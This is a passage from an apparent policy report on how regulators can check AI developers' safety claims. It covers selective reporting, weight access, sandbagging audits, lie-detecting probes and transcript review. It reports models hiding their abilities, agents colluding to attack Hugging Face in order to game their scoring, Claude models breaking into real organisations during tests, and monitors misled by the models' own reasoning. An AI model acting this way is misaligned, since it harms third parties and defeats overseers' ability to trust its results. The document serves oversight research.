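20% − (1.87 × 3%) ≈ 14.4%

The developer reports that score and releases that version. The score and all the transcripts behind it are genuine, but the version is no safer than the other 19, and its expected failure rate on a fresh test is 20%.

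The 19 missing scores would have exposed the problem. The average of all 20 has a standard error of only about 0.7 points, so it would almost certainly be well above 15%. (If the developer used the same questions for every version, the scores would tend to rise and fall together. The lowest would then be less extreme, and the average less precise.)

A developer can reasonably choose the version with the lowest score, which is probably safer than most of the others if the versions really differ. The mistake is to use that same score as evidence that the version complies. An inspector can avoid this problem by testing the chosen version on new questions. If that is impossible, the inspector needs to know how many versions the developer tried. The EU code's requirement to report all relevant evaluation results helps only if it covers results for rejected versions.

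The same arithmetic applies when a developer tries 20 sets of questions, grading rules or standing instructions on a single model and reports the most favourable result.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Testing a model on new questions reveals a lucky score, but may not help when the developer has chosen among equally accurate models to get a particular decision. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Two such models can have almost the same overall accuracy and still disagree about an individual applicant. A lender that wanted to defend a refusal could look for an accurate model whose prediction supports it.

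They define a model as acceptable if its error exceeds a reference model's by no more than a set percentage. The reference model is the one an honest analyst would choose for accuracy alone. At a tolerance of 1%, an acceptable model has at most 1.01 times the reference model's error. They mostly measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome.

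A developer can get the answer it wants from an acceptable model in two ways. It can edit a trained model's parameters, which Chou and colleagues call hard manipulation. Or it can train many models by ordinary methods and keep the one that gives that answer, which they call soft manipulation.

They prove that editing can be extremely precise. Many models convert each person's data into a list of numbers, φ(*x*), multiply those numbers by a list of weights, θ, add up the results and turn the total into a probability. To change one applicant's total by an amount Δ, the developer looks for an edit *d* to the weights such that:

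- *d* · φ(*x*) = Δ for that applicant;
- *d* · φ(*x′*) = 0 for everyone else in the scored data.

The developer can do this for anyone in the data if no person's list of numbers is a weighted sum of other people's lists. In practice, the model needs roughly as many editable parameters as there are people. Anyone with exactly the same list as the target gets the same change.

Chou and colleagues tried this on four public datasets. They edited the model for one person at a time, stayed within the 1% tolerance, and could reverse the decision for all but one person in the validation data. An inspector with only black-box access would see a model that answered consistently and was about as accurate as before.

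To study selection, they trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset, varying the model type, settings, data treatment and random starting point. They then counted the people for whom at least one acceptable model reversed the reference model's decision. They repeated the count with a stricter definition of "acceptable" that added more accuracy checks and a check on fairness between groups.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | People tested | Reversible at 1% tolerance | Reversible with several metrics |
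|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Whether an applicant will repay home-equity credit | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | Whether an applicant is a good credit risk | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

These percentages assume that the developer can pick a different model for each dispute, since no single model reversed all these decisions. But the developer might not need many models. In the German credit data, only 26 met the 1% tolerance, and together they could reverse almost half the decisions. Tightening the tolerance to 0.1% reduced the reversible share to zero for HELOC, but only to 41.5% for German credit.

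The choice of which model to report can also change an overall estimate. Chou and colleagues modelled extreme wildfire growth in California, and their reference model attributed 32% of the risk to climate change. Among models within 1% of its accuracy, the estimate ranged from −11% to 48%. Judging models on several metrics narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%, but a company facing a climate lawsuit could still use the low end to argue that climate change had almost no effect.

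They also tested Reconcile, an algorithm that uses real outcomes to settle disagreements between two models. It resolved most disagreements between a reference model and a rival, but the final decisions depended on how the rival was chosen. When the rival was the model that most strongly reversed a person's decision, both models ended up with the reversed decision for 6.5% to 41.9% of people, depending on the dataset. With a random rival, the range was 1.1% to 19.9%, partly because a random rival often agreed with the reference model from the start.

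### What disclosure reveals

Chou and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that would reveal each kind of manipulation. Each row in their table adds to the evidence in the row above.

| The auditor receives | Edited model | Model chosen from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Black-box testing as well | Passes | Passes |
| Training data and code as well | Identified | Passes |
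| A pre-registered plan as well | Identified | Identified |

An auditor with the training data and code can detect an edit by finding the code for the original model, or by rerunning it and getting a model that differs from the disclosed one. This doesn't work for selection, because rerunning the code produces exactly the disclosed model. The rejected models came from separate runs with other settings, and the developer can hand over everything needed to rebuild the chosen model without including any sign of those runs.

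The table has no row for weights. An inspector with only the weights would have the edited numbers but no original to compare them with, and would probably not notice the edit. The inspector also couldn't tell from the weights how many other models the developer had trained.

The table is based on the assumption that developers avoid outright lies, which could bring severe penalties, but are willing to be vague. A developer might describe an edit as "post-processing" or a search for a convenient answer as "model search". If a developer gives the auditor false code, even an edited model might pass.

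### Pre-registration

Pre-registration means committing to a plan before seeing the results. The developer would record which types of model it will train, which settings it will try, how it will treat the data and what rule it will use to choose the final model. An auditor could then check that the disclosed model came from the planned search and was chosen by the recorded rule. Drug regulators already require this for the statistical analysis in clinical trials.

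Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings, in areas such as insurance, hiring, credit scoring and forensic DNA analysis. Every area required some documentation. In most, regulators or courts could ask for black-box testing, and in most they could request or order access to training data or source code. None required pre-registration, although some researchers do it voluntarily. Regulators or courts might therefore catch an edited model if they used these powers, but they would normally miss selective reporting of results.

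Pre-registration is easy when an expert performs one analysis for a court case. It is harder for a product that the developer keeps updating, because even the product's goals may change. For such products, Chou and colleagues recommend that developers keep dated versions, so that a disputed decision can be checked against the version of the model that made it. They also suggest proof of training, which can reveal that a model has been edited.

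A developer could defeat pre-registration by running the search in secret and then registering a plan that leads to the model it already prefers. A plan is more convincing if the developer registers it before getting the data that will decide the result. For a safety test, the inspector could keep the questions secret until the developer has named the version it wants to release. A plan can also be too broad to rule out much, so a regulator would need to require a specific rule for choosing the model.

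These experiments used models that make predictions from tables of data. Chou and colleagues caution that language models may behave differently, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for chatbots. The disclosure problem still applies, because the files for a chosen language model may also omit the rejected ones. A developer is unlikely to train thousands of large language models from scratch, but it can easily produce many variants by changing the last stages of training or the standing instructions.

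Selection can happen without dishonesty. Chou and colleagues point out that if a developer tells an AI coding agent to improve a score, the agent might edit the model or search for a favourable one without the developer noticing.

### The case for summaries

Summaries take little work to produce and are quick to read, which matters to a regulator as short-staffed as the AI Office. They also make developers easier to compare. Raw logs may have completely different formats, but anyone can compare failure rates on the same test under the same conditions. Summaries can also protect secrets, as METR's published estimate of Anthropic's speed-up did.

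Developers can publish summaries, while complete weights and transcripts usually have to remain confidential. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that researchers at AI companies read competitors' published reports to learn how they handle problems such as monitoring. Scientists outside the companies also depend on published evidence. A regulator's confidential inspection of model weights would help neither group.

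Cotra wants developers and evaluators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. She finds companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove. Publication would also help outsiders judge evaluators by showing how they reached their conclusions. She accepts that there are limits. METR published a methods appendix with its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but not its prompts or code.

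Reporting standards can make summaries more useful. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer and colleagues (2025), proposes that a standard record accompany each evaluation, covering who the auditors were, what they examined, their methods, access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports omitted important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), sets out what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers, including how they elicited the model's abilities, what human performance they compared it with, and how they interpreted the results. A report that followed STREAM would address many of Stein-Perlman's complaints.

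These standards are most useful for revealing weak tests. They can't restore evidence that a developer has redacted, and an inspector who has only the completed form can't check whether the answers are true. But selective reporting could be made riskier by requiring the developer to state on the form how many versions it tested and how it chose among them. Without that requirement, a developer can leave out the 19 rejected versions without saying anything false, whereas with it, the developer would have to disclose them or lie to the regulator.

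## What full model weights let an inspector test

An inspector with a model's weights can ask the model new questions, retrain it, and examine its activations. Recent experiments suggest that retraining can bring out abilities that ordinary testing misses. Tools for reading activations have been less reliable.

### The argument for white-box access

Much of the debate about access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues. When it was written in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had been given only black-box access, as far as the public knew. Some companies wanted to keep access limited in this way. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

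Casper and colleagues argued that queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every possible input. They also warned that a developer who knows the tests can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying flaw. Full access to the weights lets an inspector use stronger attacks, interpretability tools and further training.

An attack is a search for inputs that make a model fail, such as the prompt most likely to produce a particular dangerous answer. With the weights, an inspector can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would raise or lower the probability of that answer, and concentrate the search on promising changes. Without the weights, the inspector has to guess or estimate the gradients from many queries. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by looking for prompts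 that broke an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

Interpretability tools examine what happens inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users' politics. If a classifier cannot tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is probably not tailoring its answers to the user's politics. Querying the model could only show that it had not pandered in the conversations tested. But a better classifier might find a signal that the first one missed. Finding a signal would not prove that the model panders, because its activations could encode a user's politics without affecting its answers in that way.

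An inspector with the full weights can train the model further, or fine-tune it, to test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse. Researchers have almost entirely undone some models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples.

Casper and colleagues called white-box access necessary but not sufficient for a good audit, and acknowledged that nobody knew how to analyse a large model's internals thoroughly. Their best evidence on attacks came from image-recognition systems, so they left open how much the same methods would help with chatbots.

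### Repeating the developer's tests and adding new ones

*Certified Safe* applies this argument to government. It proposes a US regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, whose own pilots fly new aircraft to check the manufacturer's test data. Developers of very large models would run an agreed set of safety tests, and the regulator would use its full access to repeat a representative sample of them.

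The regulator would not tell the developer which tests it planned to repeat. If the developer ran 100 tests and falsified five results, a regulator that repeated ten at random would have about a 42% chance of picking at least one falsified result. A developer that knew the ten tests in advance could falsify any of the others without the repeated tests exposing it.

*Certified Safe* also recommends that the regulator build up a private set of tests. The tests are easier to keep secret if the inspector runs the weights on a computer that the developer can't monitor.

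The inspector can also measure rare failures more precisely by reading the probabilities behind the model's answers. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question where "yes" would be dangerous. The inspector can read that probability after running the model once. Someone who could see only the answers would need to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a "yes". The inspector does not strictly need the weights for this, since a developer could supply the probabilities through an interface. The method also works poorly for long answers, because a model could give the same dangerous instructions in countless wordings.

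The weights do not include the product's safety filters, so tests on the weights alone are better for checking claims about the underlying model's abilities than claims about the product.

An inspector with two versions of the weights can compare them to see what an update changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this comparison among the techniques available to investigators with white-box access, but note that an outside regulator brought in after an incident typically has only black-box access.

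### Retraining a model that hides its abilities

A model may score low on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them or because it is concealing them, which researchers call "sandbagging". In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute and its collaborators tested whether inspectors could tell the difference.

One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities by underperforming on at least one test. The other three were honest, but some had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had to identify the two underperforming models. This team had the weights throughout, but the rules prohibited retraining for the first 160 person-hours. For the next 80 person-hours, the team could retrain the models on a few correct answers.

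| Model | Hiding abilities? | Team's confidence that it was, before retraining | After retraining was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It judged only Oak correctly and was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The team also used probes, which are small programs trained, in this case, to detect deception from a model's activations. The probes correctly raised suspicions about Cedar but also gave false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

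Retraining exposed Cedar, whose scores rose sharply after the team trained it on a single correct answer. The team also became less suspicious of Maple. It ran out of time to retrain Oak on hacking puzzles, the only tests on which Oak was hiding its ability, and so finished with two correct judgements out of five. Later analysis suggested that the team would probably have caught Oak with more time.

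Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer from the relevant test was enough to bring out all the hidden abilities. Training on a different kind of test did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. An inspector therefore needs at least one correct answer to the kind of question the model might be underperforming on. For a test about biological weapons, that answer might be dangerous, and few people could write it.

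Retraining also raised some honest models' scores, so a higher score does not prove that a model was hiding an ability. This is a problem if the inspector wants to accuse someone of concealment, but much less of one if the inspector is checking a developer's claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that can do the task after seeing one example is dangerous whether or not it was hiding the ability.

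The evidence comes from one team and a few models that researchers had trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities might be harder to bring out if a model had developed its own reasons for hiding them.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Checking for a hidden ability is easier when the inspector knows which ability to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues studied a harder problem. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded answers, and to conceal it. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. The team that failed could only query the model, while access to the weights and training data led to success, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in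 *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

This result supports the case for deeper access, but four teams are too few to settle it. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for other reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the query-only team. The experiment also tested only one model with one hidden objective. Because the teams that received the weights also received the training data, it is unclear which mattered more.

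Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models by using an AI agent as the inspector. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour by training the model on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method.

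The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time with tools that used a second AI to write many varied prompts and ran the model in unusual ways. One tool made the model continue plain text instead of answering a question, and another made it write the user's side of the conversation.

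Sheshadri and colleagues classify these as black-box tools because they don't involve looking inside the model. But an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them, so an inspector needs either the weights or a developer willing to provide an unusually flexible interface.

The white-box tools did worse. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession, but made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same milder training. On models given the tougher training, the agent's success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with the white-box tools than with chat alone.

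Some white-box tools helped with particular behaviours. In one group of models, the agent discovered a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts using chat. It succeeded in eight with a tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts, but in 15 with the best black-box tools.

The agent often used its tools poorly, ignoring some and following false leads from others. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered model often reported faults it did not have. With that tool, the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%. A more capable investigator might benefit more from white-box access. The agent also lacked the training data available in the earlier experiment, which might explain part of the difference in results.

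### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested whether more queries or more computing power could make up for an inspector's inability to look inside a model. For each of three kinds of audit, they trained a probe to do the audit and varied how much of the model's internals it could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and the probe's size, which was their measure of computing power.

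A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which produces its own activations. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. At higher levels, it received the scores or probabilities behind the answer, then activations from more and more of the hidden layers, starting with those closest to the output.

The first audit measured fairness. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and used the probe to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the main problem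 is too few outputs. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so 25 times as many queries cut it to about a fifth.

The second audit tested for substituted answers. For example, an inspector asks about one loan applicant, and a dishonest lender returns the model's answer for a different one. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

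When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or how many queries it had. Access to the numerical score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. The layer closest to the input probably helped because it retained more information about which applicant the model had assessed.

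An inspector can avoid this problem by running the weights on their own computer, where the developer can't swap the query. This works only if those weights are the ones in use.

The third audit tested lie detection on four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probe was trained on conversations in which researchers told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The table shows average AUROC.

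| Transcripts for training the probe | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer slightly outperformed a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less to the probe's score. An inspector might therefore get most of the benefit without seeing the whole model. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, because the probe could already detect most of Gemma's lies from the text.

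The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the scores for Llama and Mistral's model were 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. Training a probe on more transcripts often made it slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, probably because it had learned features specific to the original kind. An inspector rarely knows in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how a probe would perform in a real inspection.

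These figures do not measure the full value of having the weights. Goyal and colleagues varied access to activations but did not let the probes retrain the models, and left access to weights and training data for future work. Two of the three audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs. The charts also show the best of 64 runs at each setting, which makes every setting look somewhat better than a typical run would. Still, the study gives regulators a good reason to ask for different resources for different claims. For a fairness claim, an inspector should usually ask for more queries before asking for access to the model's internals.

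### Having the weights without understanding the model

Tools for reading activations are improving, but they still can't reliably explain why a model behaves as it does. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that had helped in earlier experiments with planted behaviours. One answers questions about a model's activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third breaks them down into a list of concepts.

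Karvonen and colleagues applied the tools to behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number. An AI predictor read the conversation and had to judge whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for both models studied and for predictors from three companies.

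The tools' output often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. When a change did affect behaviour, the tool that describes activations in words explicitly identified the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. An inspector could learn that a model's activations represented a user's nationality and still not know whether nationality had affected its answer.

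Editing the prompt and running the model again was much more informative. Gemma made its coding mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". This experiment requires only black-box access, but someone has to notice the behaviour first, whereas an interpretability tool might point to a problem nobody had thought to look for.

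Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved the tools that describe a model's activations in words. Their versions draw on several layers, make fewer false claims and do better on auditing tests, including one for catching a model's silent fabrications. But training the tools for too long made them worse at some of the tests. Since the tools can still make false claims, an inspector should treat their descriptions as leads to check by experiment, and not rely on them alone as evidence of a violation.

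Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a developer can plant a backdoor in certain simple networks that no feasible inspection would find, even with the full weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. It means that access to the weights, even with better tools, can't guarantee that an inspector will find every planted behaviour, though it doesn't show that today's chatbots contain such backdoors.

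### Computing power and staff

A regulator that received the weights of a leading model would need powerful hardware to run it. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the regulator would need at least eight to load the model, and more to run large numbers of tests quickly.

Retraining every parameter by standard methods takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 8,000 gigabytes for the same model, which would require at least 57 of those chips. The regulator could greatly reduce this requirement by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, as Sheshadri and colleagues did to implant behaviours in their 56 models. Inspectors could also use the developer's computers, but the developer might then be able to watch the tests.

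Skilled staff may be harder to get than chips. In the sandbagging experiment, the inspectors spent 240 person-hours on five models, or six weeks' work for one person, and still got three wrong. They had also prepared many of their methods before those hours began. Real evaluators often have less time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

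Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for on-site inspection. The agency employs more than 300 expert inspectors, over twice the AI Office's entire staff. Even with outside experts, the AI Office would need enough expertise of its own to choose the right tests and judge the results.

AI agents could do some of the work. Karvonen and colleagues' agents ran five to 15 experiments on each behaviour they investigated, at a cost of about $1 to $2 per investigation. At that rate, a regulator could run 10,000 investigations for about $10,000 to $20,000, plus the cost of staff to check the findings. Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment involved more than 11,000 investigations, far more than teams of people could have completed.

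Regulators who request a model's weights should also request the developer's fine-tuning code and settings. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often spend weeks or months finding the right ones. An inspector who had to work them out from scratch could use up the whole inspection before learning anything about the model.

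## What complete evaluation transcripts show

Inspectors need transcripts to find out what happened in tests a developer has already run, because model weights hold no record of those tests. A score usually records only whether the model completed the task. A transcript can also show that the model refused, that its tools were broken, that it cheated or that it damaged someone else's systems, along with the reasons it gave. But developers now produce far more transcripts than anyone can read, so inspectors have to rely on samples, searches and AI models that read transcripts for them.

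### Why a model failed

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model tried. The UK AI Security Institute checked 6,390 transcripts from its own hacking tests for signs that models hadn't tried, and for other problems. It had given nine models ten attempts each at 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, the flag. The models dated from February 2024 to May 2025 and came from two developers, which the institute called A and B. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

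Staff first read a sample of failed attempts and noted anything odd. They then counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts, searched for telltale phrases, and had a language model label the messages in a subset of them.

The worst problem was with a model called B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in these were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed this into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These attempts were scored as failures. The institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

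Refusals can greatly lower a score. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 28% of its runs on a set of hacking tasks. If the model refused to start the task in 30% of those runs, it succeeded in 40% of the rest.

Other models gave up less openly. A1, B2 and B3 would work on a task for a while, then declare it impossible, ask for help or tell the user what to do next. B1, B2 and B3 used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the test instructions required one in every message. Two of developer A's models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the testers had set it to "high". If a developer truthfully reported that setting, an inspector without the transcripts would have no reason to doubt that the models had reasoned at length.

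The search method also affected the results. A phrase search found a refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%, but the language model's labels suggested that B5 hardly ever refused. The labelling covered only a few tasks and measured the share of messages that were refusals, so a single refusal in a long transcript barely changed the result. It also covered only B5's commentary messages, more than three-quarters of which were empty.

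The institute could not determine from the transcripts how well the models would have done with better instructions. An inspector who finds signs of a weak test still has to run the model again to measure its abilities.

### Harm outside the test

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six of them. Anthropic counted these as three incidents because Claude attacked the same company in four of the runs.

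Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the four related runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

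The scores for these runs could show only whether Claude had found the flag. Complaints would not have revealed the break-ins either, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had not noticed them. The transcripts had contained the evidence, in some cases since April, but Anthropic didn't find it until July. The company acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

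### The reasons a model gives

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, as Claude had written in its reasoning. After a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

During the original run, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the run's tool outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. In the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but usually explained it away or ignored it while pursuing its task.

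Anthropic also edited the transcript at particular points and reran the model from there. When it added signs at one point that the internet was real, Mythos 5 said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But the model carried on in about 45% of replays either way. It abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when Anthropic inserted a line saying outright that the host was on the public internet. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explained less of its behaviour than the transcript suggested.

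Replays can also show whether a model's behaviour in one run was typical. In the original run, the research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic presented this in July as a hopeful sign, but in most replays from the same transcript, the model kept attacking. An inspector who read only the original transcript would have overestimated the model's caution. Inspectors need the model as well as the transcript to run this check.

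Written reasoning can mislead AI readers too. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify them as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. An inspector should therefore have an AI reader review each transcript both with and without the reasoning.

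### Finding six runs among 141,006

Suppose an inspector had asked for a random sample of Anthropic's transcripts instead of searching them. If there are *N* runs, *K* of them contain a problem, and the inspector draws *n* at random, the chance of drawing at least one problem run is:

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The approximation is very close when there are few problem runs. For a sample of 100:

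1 − (1 − 100/141,006)^6 ≈ 0.4%

For a 95% chance, the inspector would need to draw this share of the runs:

n/N ≈ 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

That is about 55,400 transcripts, and they would probably still not include all three incidents. Two of the incidents involved only one run each, so a 39% sample would have about a 13% chance of including all three. The inspector would need about 97% of the runs to have a 95% chance.

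The share of transcripts the inspector needs depends on the number of problem runs and hardly at all on the total number of runs. If there were six problem runs in a million, the inspector would still need 39% of the transcripts, or about 393,000.

Random sampling is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. B4 refused in about 30% of its attempts, so ten random transcripts would have had a 97% chance of including at least one refusal. A random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of how often something happens, which a search for bad examples can't do by itself.

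Targeted search is better than random sampling for rare problems that leave a recognisable trace, such as a public web address in a test that should have had no internet access. If an archive contains *K* problem runs and a search finds each one independently with probability *s*, it finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K*. With six problem runs, a search that finds each with probability one half has a 98% chance of finding at least one. A random sample would have to include half the archive to match that.

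In practice, misses are often related. The AI agents Anthropic used for its first search missed a whole set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs. Since Anthropic had not scanned this set in July, a random sample of any size from the 141,006 runs apparently could not have found the fourth incident.

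Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, which narrowed them to 9.2 million, or about 2%, and then had Claude review those. This search found all four incidents again. The four don't include a case from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model used it to take unauthorised actions.

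An inspector can check a search by reading a random sample of the transcripts it rejected. This would expose a search that had missed a common problem. If 300 sampled transcripts contain no problems, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rejected transcripts do. But 1% of 141,006 runs is about 1,400, so a clean sample would not rule out another six break-ins.

### The Hugging Face investigation

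The most detailed public test of what outsiders can learn from transcripts is the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July:

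- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
- What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
- What were the key actions, and in what order?
- What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did the agents try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did different copies of the models work together, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

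OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, and how well OpenAI investigated the incident. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work.

The incident began when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be hacked in the required way. About 1,200 agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, found a way to communicate through Artifactory, the software that supplied them with program packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

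Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained the flag by the intended method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. An agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed, and its score would have looked like evidence of hacking skill.

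The transcripts also included the agents' raw reasoning, which showed that many knew the attack was outside their task. One agent's stated reason for joining in was "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found between three and six genuine cases of an agent thinking about alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to alert one.

### What the fuller set of transcripts changed

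OpenAI originally planned one visit, but invited the investigators back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | By searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or the vulnerabilities used |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As before |
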